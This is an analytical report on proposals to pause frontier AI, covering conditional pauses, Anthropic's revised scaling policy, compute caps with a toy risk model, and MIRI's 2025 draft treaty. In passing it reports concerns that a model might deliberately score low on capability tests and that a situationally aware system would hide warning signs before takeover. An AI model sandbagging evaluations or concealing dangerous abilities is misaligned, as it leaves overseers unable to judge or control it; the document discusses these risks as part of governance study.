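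Hubinger saw a political advantage in this. He thought companies would give up possible future profits more willingly than present ones, and people who doubt that today's methods lead to dangerous AI could accept a rule they expect never to apply. He wanted companies to commit first and governments to then make those commitments compulsory.

Hubinger's plan relied on two kinds of test. A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, such as copying itself to other computers. A *safety evaluation* tests whether it would try. Hubinger believed that researchers could do capability evaluations reliably, with extra training to bring out hidden abilities, but that nobody yet knew how to do safety evaluations. Weak models could therefore pass because they were incapable of takeover. Once a model might be capable of it, the developer would have to stop unless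 it understood the model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception.

The plan works only if people can see the danger before it becomes irreversible. A test has to detect a dangerous ability when the model first has it, the result has to be clear enough to act on, and the developer has to stop before the model uses the ability or somebody steals the model. The plan could fail if a model deliberately scored low or if its abilities combined in an unforeseen way. Hubinger wanted outside auditors to guard against deliberate low scores. He also expected most dangerous abilities to develop together, so that a test for one would warn of the others, and he pointed out that researchers could check this.

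Critics doubted that the tests were ready. Commenting on Hubinger's post, one reader asked for specific tests with specific consequences, evidence that they would work, and a way to deal with competitors who ignored them. Another feared that companies under pressure to fill the gaps would only create the appearance of understanding. At the start of 2025, a reviewer thought voluntary policies were not "pauses done right", but that similar international regulation might be.

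The conditional pause thus depends on rejecting the unknown-threshold premise, or at least on finding the threshold in time. For someone who accepts all six premises, the only safe version would set the trigger far below any plausible danger level, and developers might have to stop almost at once. Hubinger recognised this connection and thought the best route to a full stop was a policy whose conditions were essentially impossible to meet.

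### Anthropic's rewritten commitment

Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, grouping safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", with stricter ones for more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026.

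Anthropic said the old version of its Responsible Scaling Policy had done some good. To meet the policy's third level, which dealt mainly with chemical and biological weapons, the company built better filters for dangerous requests and activated them in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

The tests had been less useful as an alarm. Anthropic found that models clearly approached the thresholds in its policy, but often could not tell whether they had crossed them. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were already available by the time such studies finished. When unsure, the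 company added the safeguards anyway. These were a relatively small burden, but a pause would be a far larger one, and Anthropic admitted that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act.

The company gave two further reasons. Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness, and one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

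Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it calls nonbinding and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. It no longer promises to meet the stricter standards alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument combines two of Belrose's objections from 2023.

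Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The original promise was therefore weaker than it looked, and the company can still revise the new version.

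Anthropic has kept some commitments that depend on its competitors. It aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. For those commitments, a dangerous test result is no longer enough to make the company stop, because it must also be confident that its rivals are following the recommendations. The leading companies took up that problem later in 2026, when they called for slowing down together.

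## Compute caps set far below the frontier, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic often could not determine from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which is a serious problem for any plan to stop when tests reveal a danger. A compute cap avoids this problem because a regulator can enforce a limit on FLOP without judging how capable the finished system is.

The strictest proposals cap training compute at 10^24 FLOP. By late 2025 the largest training runs had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times as much, and developers have probably gone further since. Millions of people use the resulting systems, and no takeover has occurred. Advocates say a ban on new systems trained with hundreds of times less compute is still needed, mainly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system takes and because better methods keep reducing the amount.

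### The ladder in the dark

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Every rung brings five times as much money as the one below, except the top one, which makes the ladder explode and kills everyone. Nobody knows how many rungs there are. A company that has climbed ten rungs knows only that none of them was the top one, and still has a strong financial reason to try the eleventh.

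MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* uses a car instead. A driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead, but has almost no idea how far, should brake hard. Both images assume the reach premise, since the driver already knows the cliff exists, and both leave out what people lose by stopping.

Developers have formulas, called scaling laws, that predict how a model improves as its training computation grows. But the laws predict only cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next piece of text it has not seen. Nobody can reliably predict from a loss whether a model will have a given ability, such as doing AI research unaided. Researchers could try to link the loss to benchmark scores, but they would need benchmarks that match real-world ability, and those are notoriously hard to make. The laws also hold only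 if methods and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

The ladder explains why someone might not want to train more capable models, but not why they would cap new models below the current level. MIRI thinks that today's frontier models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, and its agreement would let people go on using them. MIRI gives several reasons for setting the cap on new models lower. The agreement might take a year or two to come into force, and by then a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a better system than it does now. Current models may also be close to dangerous abilities. Some companies say they cannot rule out that their models give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and MIRI thinks AI could plausibly do frontier AI research by itself within a couple of years.

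As under PauseAI's proposal, older systems would stay on sale while the law banned weaker new ones. The cap would therefore protect the companies that had taken the greatest risks before it took effect.

### Putting numbers on the ladder

A toy model makes the argument easier to examine. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured any of its inputs. Suppose that, with today's methods, a dangerous system takes somewhere between 10^25 and 10^31 FLOP to train, and that the threshold is equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold steps between them. Runs of 5 × 10^26 have done no such harm, which rules out the first 1.7 steps and leaves 4.3. The chance that the next tenfold increase crosses the threshold is therefore

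1 / 4.3 ≈ 0.23,

or about 23%. More generally, if the range ends at 10^*U* and the largest safe run so far used 10^*F* FLOP, the chance is 1 / (*U* − *F*). Once developers have passed the bottom of the range, it no longer affects the answer.

| Largest run grows to | Chance that this step is fatal, if earlier ones were not | Total chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 23% | 23% |
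| 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 30% | 47% |
| 5 × 10^29 FLOP | 43% | 70% |
| 5 × 10^30 FLOP | 77% | 93% |

The model assumes that the threshold definitely exists and gives no warning, so each safe step makes the next one more dangerous by leaving fewer places where the threshold could be. A long safe record therefore isn't reassuring the way it is in ordinary engineering. The usual precaution of taking smaller steps doesn't help either, because ten small steps in place of one large one would still have a combined 23% chance of crossing the threshold.

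### How better methods erode a cap

If the danger lies above the present frontier, governments could ban training runs larger than 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but algorithmic progress would weaken that cap. Researchers describe this effect in terms of effective compute, the amount of computation needed to get the same result with today's methods.

At the estimated threefold saving each year, effective compute under a fixed cap grows tenfold in about 2.1 years. MIRI says that more recent data show a much faster trend. At sixfold a year, a guess used here only for comparison, a tenfold gain takes about 1.3 years. A cap at the frontier would therefore slow the growth of effective compute without stopping it. If training compute would otherwise have grown fivefold a year while methods improved threefold, the cap would reduce annual growth in effective compute from fifteenfold to threefold.

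A cap at 10^24 FLOP is 500 times below today's largest runs. Developers training at the cap would need about 5.7 years to match those runs if methods became three times as efficient each year (3^5.7 ≈ 500), and about 3.5 years if they became six times as efficient. In the toy model, developers would spend that time only repeating steps that people have already survived. The table gives the chance that somebody has crossed the threshold after a given number of years.

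| Years after the cap | Cap at 5 × 10^26, methods 3× a year | Cap at 5 × 10^26, methods 6× a year | Cap at 10^24, methods 3× a year | Cap at 10^24, methods 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 55% | 90% | 0% | 28% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 48% | 100% |

The zeros depend on the assumption that a new run would be as harmless as today's largest runs have been if it used no more effective compute than they did. MIRI is less sure, and describes its limit as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the methods and data that exist before the agreement, is not enough to train a superintelligence.

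Progress is also uneven from year to year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. In the toy model, if the cap were set at the frontier, another invention of that size would carry a 20% chance of disaster, perhaps before regulators had heard of it.

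There is also little reason to expect methods to run out of room for improvement soon. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, possibly more. This is an estimate of the physical limit, not a forecast of what researchers will achieve. But a gain of seven orders of magnitude would be enough to take a run of 10^24 FLOP to the top of the toy model's range.

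Governments could lower the cap to keep pace, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023. To offset a threefold annual gain for ten years, they would have to reduce a cap of 10^24 FLOP to about 1.7 × 10^19. Sixteen H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023, would need about two years to do 10^24 FLOP. They could do 1.7 × 10^19 in about 18 minutes, and a single chip could in under five hours. Although inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips, they can't monitor every computer that could do a computation this small.

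### Other assumptions about the threshold

The 23% depends almost entirely on the upper limit of the range, which nobody knows. Other guesses at that limit give very different risks for the next tenfold step.

| Assumption about the threshold | Chance that the next tenfold step crosses it |
|---|---|
| Anywhere from 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP | 77% |
| Anywhere from 10^25 to 10^31 FLOP | 23% |
| Anywhere from 10^25 to 10^35 FLOP | 12% |
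| An even chance at the outset that no threshold exists; otherwise 10^25 to 10^31 | 10% |
| A bell curve centred on 10^33, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude | 2% |

Someone who doubts the reach premise will prefer the last two rows. The risk in those rows is still not negligible if the loss is permanent, but it no longer clearly outweighs the benefits of a better system and gives little reason to go back to 10^24.

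Some researchers would put the threshold much lower. The post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives a 75% chance that, after a few years of work on making the AI more efficient, one high-end gaming PC of that year could run an AI of human ability at human speed. Training it might take far more computation. But if the estimate is right, a cap on training would have to prevent anyone from creating such a system, because police could not find every PC that ran a stolen copy.

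The same reasoning would also have led to advice to stop in 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Someone who thought the threshold could lie anywhere between there and 10^31 would have put the risk of the next tenfold step at 13% and advised against it. Developers have since taken that step and two more, with no takeover. This is only weak evidence against the reasoning, which gave a 57% chance of reaching 5 × 10^26 FLOP unharmed. But the reasoning leads to the same advice at every level of compute, so anyone who thinks the systems since GPT-3 have been worth having needs a further reason to stop now, such as evidence that dangerous abilities are close.

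Warnings would change the result much more than a different range would. If there is an 80% chance that trouble becomes visible before the threshold, and developers stop when they see it, the risk of the next step falls from 23% to about 5%. Small steps also become worthwhile, because they give people more chances to notice trouble. This is Christiano's picture of gradual progress. Under it, a cap at or slightly above the frontier that regulators raise after each safe step would make more sense than one far below.

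Yudkowsky answers that a system able to understand its situation would hide the trouble. If he is right, the 80% is much too high, and taking more small steps would not raise it. The dispute over how low to set a cap is therefore largely the old dispute over warnings, which counting FLOP cannot settle.

### The proposals of 2023 to 2025

The 10^24 figure goes back to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti drafted with Akash Wasil in 2023. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21, and governments would lower both thresholds as methods improved. The parties would also test emergency plans, protect whistleblowers, commit to avoiding an arms race and negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the rules.

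In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) explained the choice of 10^24 FLOP by describing it as roughly the size of ChatGPT. GPT-4 had already passed 10^25, so the cap was less than a tenth of the frontier when he proposed it. Much of the present 500-fold gap opened later, because developers trained larger models while the proposed cap stayed the same.

Miotti gave several reasons for thinking the danger was near. The roboticist Hans Moravec had extrapolated in 1998 that computers would match the processing power of the human brain in the 2020s. GPT-4 had outscored 90% of people on the American bar exam. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. Miotti added that the vast majority of AI development needs far less than 10^24 FLOP, so a cap at that level would affect few people. This is a good reason not to set the cap much lower. The other reasons suggest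 that governments should hurry, but they would support a cap of 10^23 or 10^25 about as well.

Unlike Yudkowsky's essay, Miotti's plan exempts one international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), from the cap. Companies training below the cap but above a lower "danger threshold" would have to prove their systems safe before training them, whereas the companies' own scaling policies let them proceed until a test found a danger. Miotti admits that AI experts do not yet know how to provide such proof.

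The exception for the laboratory makes sense only if a careful project can make progress that companies in a race cannot. If any superintelligence built with current methods would escape its makers, the laboratory's would too, despite its international backing and inspectors. Miotti thinks a careful project can make that progress because the cap would remove the race, and he would let the laboratory build powerful systems only once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence of safety. His version of the any-developer premise is therefore milder than Yudkowsky's, since it holds that any *hurried* developer is enough for a catastrophe.

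Miotti wanted the United States or Britain to impose a national cap first and then draft the treaty, with most of the major AI powers signing within a year of the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Neither country did so.

*A Narrow Path*, which Miotti's group ControlAI published in 2024, sets out a response to extinction risk meant to hold for at least 20 years. It begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, during which countries would build the institutions for safely developing more capable AI. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a cap that held effective compute constant would have to fall by a factor of about 3.5 billion over those 20 years. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would drop to what a gaming graphics card can do in a few seconds. Nobody could enforce that, so a 20-year plan has to slow research as well as limit computation.

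In March 2025, *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, suggested a much higher cap: a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on the computation behind any AI model's output. That was more than anyone had then used. Aguirre had published an earlier version of the essay in 2023. Like the drafters of the 2023 treaty, he wanted the figure to be adjustable. In the toy model, going from 5 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP carries a 7% risk, even before methods improve.

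Aguirre accepts that risk partly because he would combine the cap with strict liability and licences. The cap would stop a runaway to superintelligence, while liability and licences would deter companies from building systems that combine high intelligence, high autonomy and great generality, which he thinks pose the most acute danger. His list of dangers is also longer than MIRI's and includes concentrated power, mass unemployment and war between states that see a rival about to win. He says many of these would remain even if researchers solved alignment.

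He would also limit how fast a system may run, to 10^20 FLOP per second, which by his rough conversion is about 100,000 H100 chips. A limit on training controls what a system can do, and a speed limit adds control over how much it can do in a day, including how many copies can work at once and how fast they think. The speed premise supports this second limit most directly, because governments would have longer to react if a system did AI research at a pace people could follow.

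Aguirre thinks chips could enforce both limits. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key and work only with a list of approved chips, which would restrict the size of a cluster. It could also carry a licence for a fixed amount of computation and, once that was used up, stop until the licensor renewed it. One company makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips and another makes most of the chips, so regulators would need only a few firms to cooperate. Phones already have similar locks. But Aguirre concedes that the scheme would cover more machines, including smaller ones, as hardware improved, and would raise privacy objections.

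Most laws and proposals that mention a compute threshold are milder than these. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties, and a California law applies to models above 10^26 FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals since 2023, recommends a treaty with a threshold above which developers would have to meet safety requirements. None of the three would forbid a company to train a large model.

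### Is training computation a good measure of danger?

A compute threshold has to be more accurate if it bans models than if it only triggers regulatory review. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, start from the fact that a law has to identify the models that deserve regulators' attention. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose 2024 paper MIRI cites, argue that training computation is the best available first filter, but that regulators should not use it alone to decide what a developer must do. A developer whose harmless model is caught by a filter loses some time on paperwork, whereas a ban on the same model would keep everyone from using it. Evidence that thresholds work well as filters therefore gives only limited support to a cap.

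Sara Hooker, another researcher whom MIRI cites, is more sceptical. She complained in 2024 that a surprisingly popular approach to AI risk equates the computation behind a model with its tendency to cause harm. She argued that the relationship is uncertain and changes quickly, and that thresholds like those governments had adopted were likely to fail.

Later developments give her view some support. Developers now spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and an automatic procedure reinforces whatever led to a correct answer. This can make a model much more capable with relatively little computation. According to Epoch, GPT-5 probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, because OpenAI put more effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller base model. A rule based on total training FLOP would therefore probably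 have ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is more capable.

Caps on training compute also miss the computation a model does when it is used. A model that works longer on a problem, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, can outperform a larger model that answers immediately. Scher and colleagues see OpenAI's o-series as an early sign that AI may come to depend less on large training runs.

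Distillation is an especially awkward problem for a cap that leaves existing models in use. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives the small model some of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. Under such a cap set at 10^24 FLOP, developers could legally use the largest models from before the ban to train new models below the limit.

Training computation can also understate what a system can do. Aguirre points out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training computation. It is superhuman at its task but has no prospect of seizing control. A narrow system with harmful uses, such as one that designed viruses, might need just as little computation.

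These gaps shorten the delay that a low cap creates. MIRI describes DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B as near-frontier models, though they took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the computation of the largest runs. If a system five times above the cap is already almost as capable as one 500 times above it, developers could catch up in about a year and a half at a threefold annual gain, or in 11 months at a sixfold gain, instead of the 5.7 and 3.5 years calculated earlier. The true interval probably lies between these estimates, because near-frontier models still fall short of the frontier.

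### How supporters of a cap reply

Supporters concede most of these points. MIRI would prefer to limit abilities, but a dangerous system might be impossible to contain by the time anyone could test what it can do. Developers know a training run's FLOP before it starts, and inspectors can check the figure by monitoring chips. Supporters also count computation outside the main training stage. MIRI sets a separate, lower limit on further training of existing models. Aguirre would add up all the computation that contributed to an output, including data preparation, fine-tuning and running the model. If another AI had produced some of the training data, that AI's computation would count too, so distillation would not reset the total.

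Another reply is that a poor measure calls for a wider margin. If reinforcement learning and distillation can together make a run ten times as effective as its FLOP suggests, the cap should be ten times lower. This reasoning explains much of the gap between 10^24 and the frontier, but it could justify ever lower caps, since someone can always imagine another trick. MIRI sees a practical limit, because each reduction in the cap makes violations harder to detect. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 on a thousand. MIRI gave this problem little weight when it chose its thresholds.

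People with other aims might want an equally low cap. MIRI mentions someone worried about job losses, for whom even slightly better systems could do harm. That person would want a cap low enough to stop anyone from training a better model than those already on sale, even without fearing a takeover or believing that the danger threshold is unknown. MIRI wants a low cap as a precaution, and would presumably accept a higher one if somebody found out where the danger starts.

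The most important reply is to restrict research. FLOP track ability fairly well when methods stay the same but poorly when they change, so MIRI would let developers of medium-sized models use techniques from before the agreement but none invented later. The annual threefold or sixfold gain would then mostly disappear, and scaling laws might give useful predictions. Scher and colleagues add that other approaches to AI might need far less computation than today's networks, in which case a cap on FLOP would not constrain them. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no way to make a cap last without it.

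## MIRI's treaty drafts of 2025

The limits on research and the cap of 10^24 FLOP come from a complete draft agreement, which MIRI published in two versions in 2025. MIRI had spent most of its history on alignment, and in 2020 it conceded that a main line of its research had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better. In a communications plan that May, it said its goal was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

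MIRI's leaders no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time, and the public reaction to ChatGPT had made governments look easier to persuade. These two judgments turn a belief in takeover into a demand for a halt. MIRI then set up a Technical Governance Team to work out what a halt would require in practice.

### The September draft and the November agreement

MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September 2025 alongside the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Members of Congress had been asking what legislation would help. MIRI answered that its staff were not policy experts and had "possibly made some foolish mistakes" in the draft, which it said was meant for a world whose leaders already accepted the danger.

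The Technical Governance Team published its revised agreement, by Scher and colleagues, that November, and it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. The revision keeps the same numerical limits but changes who holds power.

| | September draft | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Governing body | A new International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-seat council, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council | An Executive Council that starts with the United States and China alone |
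| Decisions | Mostly by majority vote | By consensus, so either country can block them |
| Main verifier | The agency | American and Chinese intelligence services, with a technical body to coordinate them |
| Medium-sized training runs | Developers report in advance, and silence for 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must approve each run in writing |
| Training methods | No list of approved methods | Only methods on an approved list |

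MIRI had already recognized that governments might not trust the central agency in its first design to stay independent of its strongest members. The November version openly gives those members control. Other countries may join, and the council may invite some of them to its debates, but they get a vote only if the two founders admit them. This should make the rules quick to change, but it gives other countries little reason to see the arrangement as fair.

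### What developers could still train

Under Article I, members may not develop superintelligence or allow anyone in their territory to do so. Because nobody knows when further progress would produce it, they must also forbid work that would "materially advance" toward it. Article II defines the terms, Article III sets up the council and its technical body, and Article IV limits training:

- Developers may train a new model with up to 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone.
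- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they must submit their code and an estimate of the computation, and let inspectors examine the data. The technical body can stop a run if the model shows worrying abilities.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Further training of a model that existed before the agreement is illegal above 10^23 FLOP.

Existing models have a lower limit because, by mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download many of them, so governments could not stop people from using them, but might limit how much people improve them.

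The technical body can make exceptions for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objects. Under Article XIII, it also tests newly trained models to check whether the limits are still low enough. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that would need further study.

### A worked example: fine-tuning on 256 chips

Suppose a company owns 256 H100 chips and wants to spend 30 days fine-tuning an openly available model from 2025, which means training it further for a particular purpose. Scher and colleagues assume low-precision arithmetic and chips that are busy half the time, which works out at about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second for each H100. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the company would use

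256 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is more than six times the limit for existing models, so the agreement forbids it. The company could fine-tune for about 11 hours without approval, or for up to 4.6 days in total if the inspectors approved. It could also ask to use the same chips for the full 30 days to train a new model from scratch, because 6.6 × 10^23 is below the limit of 10^24 for new models. The new model would probably be weaker than a leading open model of 2025, since DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took roughly six to eight times as much computation.

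The company would also have to put its chips in a monitored facility, since they exceed the limit of 16 for unmonitored clusters. It could still own them and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. If it did the 30-day run without permission, Article II would create a presumption that it was trying to build superintelligence, whatever its real purpose.

A smaller owner could break the rule more easily. Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 chips partly because that many would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which makes it impractical to train a large new model in secret. But 16 chips would reach the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of an existing model in 73 days. The articles also don't specify whether several short fine-tuning runs on one model count together. Scher and colleagues expect that the technical body might have to lower the chip limit, perhaps to eight.

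### Registering chips and watching how people use them

Article V gives members 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, and move it to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

Article VI covers new chips. Inspectors would follow them from the factory to a declared site, and a factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making them. The council could also limit yearly production to keep any country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China does not recognise it as a state. The draft suggests that Taiwan follow the agreement without signing, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons.

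Declared sites could go on running existing models. Under Article VII, inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun the jobs that operators had declared to check that nobody was secretly training new models. Another check would be to connect chips with slow cables, which would cripple training but still let finished models run, because training with 2025 methods requires chips to exchange far more data. If inspectors could not verify what a site was doing, its operator would have to switch the chips off.

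Scher and colleagues would eventually like to replace most on-site inspection with tamper-resistant controls built into the chips, but they think robust versions are two to five years away.

The arrangement depends on existing models being fairly safe to run. In August 2025 the authors judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. Once a model can do so, slow cables no longer help, because using the model is itself dangerous. Verification would become harder and more expensive, and the authors concede it might become impossible.

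### What inspectors could find

Smaller clusters are harder to detect. For each cluster size, Scher and colleagues estimate how long the chips would take to reach the cap, when governments should have registered them, and which methods would find them.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity use, sales records |
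| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, interviews with staff |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Inspections, payments to owners, sting operations |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Payments to owners, sting operations, watching the black market |

The largest sites use as much electricity as a small city and are almost impossible to hide. A government might disguise one as an aluminium smelter, which uses comparable power, so the authors suggest inspecting smelters too. The smallest clusters are harder to find. Article V requires governments to find them all within 120 days, although the authors' timetable allows two years.

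Many chips are also already missing from official records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A secret project with 1,000 of them, 1% of the lower estimate, could break the cap in 12 days, but it would need about 16 years to match the largest run of 2025, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With 10,000 chips it would need 1.6 years, but satellites could probably find a site of that size. Secret training is therefore a serious threat mainly if better methods make small clusters much more powerful, which is one reason the agreement also restricts research.

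A member that suspects cheating can request a short-notice inspection under Article X, and the suspected country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council must approve the inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The September draft required only a majority of the 15 seats. Under Article XI, a member accused of a violation must explain itself within five days, but the same veto applies, and neither founder is likely to vote for a finding against itself.

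Under the draft treaty, neither country would rely on the council. Each would run its own intelligence effort, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned. Whistleblowers would be offered asylum, and contracts requiring their silence would be void. These measures might well reveal a large project, which needs chip suppliers, builders and hundreds of staff, but they would be much less useful for finding a few people working with ordinary computers.

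A government that openly violated the treaty by seizing a site with 100,000 H100s could match the largest training run of 2025 in about 58 days, and other countries would have to stop it before then. Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them could extend that period to a decade or more. The authors decided against this because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI and are optimistic that determined governments could act in time.

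### The research ban

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research: better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of training it outside monitored sites, better chip manufacturing, and more powerful or efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Members could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal as long as it did not improve general abilities.

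Under Article IX, each country would have an agency to enforce the ban, with penalties heavy enough to deter violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. In a footnote, the authors suggest that governments might widen the definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence at everyone else's expense.

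How intrusive the monitoring would be depends on how many people it covers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Two superpowers could feasibly watch 5,000 people who mostly work near large clusters. But Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of researchers could develop a completely different approach on ordinary hardware, and inspectors would be least likely to notice such a project.

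The strongest legal objection is that governments would be suppressing ideas that private citizens had thought of themselves. American law already does this with nuclear weapons information, which is secret from the moment someone creates it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violates freedom of speech. The authors cite the rule as a precedent and acknowledge that its constitutionality is unresolved.

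The ban could also interfere with the alignment research that is supposed to allow the ban to end. Alignment researchers helped develop training on human feedback, which made models follow instructions better and also made ChatGPT a successful product. Under the agreement, officials would have to decide whether an idea like this was safety work or a forbidden improvement. The approved list should settle the status of old techniques, but not of new ones, which alignment may need.

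Belrose warned in 2023 that enforcing a worldwide pause could lead to tyranny. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse enforcement powers, and propose narrow legal authority, transparency and joint control by several countries. They think the alternative is worse, since an aligned superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. This comparison only works if a developer aligns a superintelligence, which they doubt will happen soon. Given that doubt, the better defence of enforcement powers is that extinction would be worse than tyranny.

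### Countries outside the agreement

Members would first try to persuade other countries to join. Only members could own large clusters of AI chips, and a country that joined would get access to them. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, and would need the technical body's permission to sell them other advanced chips, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Staying outside could therefore be very expensive.

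If trade pressure and sanctions fail, Article XII allows members to sabotage an outsider's AI project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. Members must have credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence and, except in emergencies, use force only as a last resort. They must also limit the damage to civilians, publish their reasons and stop when the threat has gone. They may not annex territory. Other members promise not to retaliate. Abecassis, one of the four authors, compares the agreement to the defensive military coalitions that former enemies have formed against urgent common threats.

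The authors think that being explicit about force makes deterrence more credible and abuse less likely. Their precedents include the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states carry out such attacks, but they are weak evidence that the attacks are lawful. Article XII invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have long disputed whether Article 51 permits striking first.

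MIRI noted in September that Iran had agreed to keep its working centrifuges at two sites, and that both were among the targets in 2025. MIRI took this as evidence that gathering dangerous equipment in known places makes it easier to destroy. But a country deciding whether to declare its data centres could see the same case as a reason to hide them. The November text keeps MIRI's argument but leaves out Iran.

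Two details increase the danger of war. First, any member may strike without asking the council, and the council's later review requires a consensus that includes the country that struck, if that country is a founder. Second, under Article II, any unauthorised training run above the limits is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, even if it is hundreds of times smaller than the runs of 2025. Force would still have to be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out bombing a company over a 30-day fine-tuning job, but the government considering the strike would make that judgment.

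Making China a founder removes the most dangerous target that critics of Yudkowsky's 2023 essay had in mind. Russia, which has nuclear weapons, would start outside the agreement, and the authors hope that pressure from the United States and China would bring it in. They offer no comparable remedy if a founder breaks the agreement.

### How long the agreement lasts

The agreement has no end date. Article XIV provides for a review every three years, and the council can amend the text only by consensus. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt, such as a field of alignment research with a years-long record of success, but the articles do not include them. The United States or China could therefore prolong the halt indefinitely by refusing to amend the agreement, which is the danger Bostrom saw in a tightly enforced ban.

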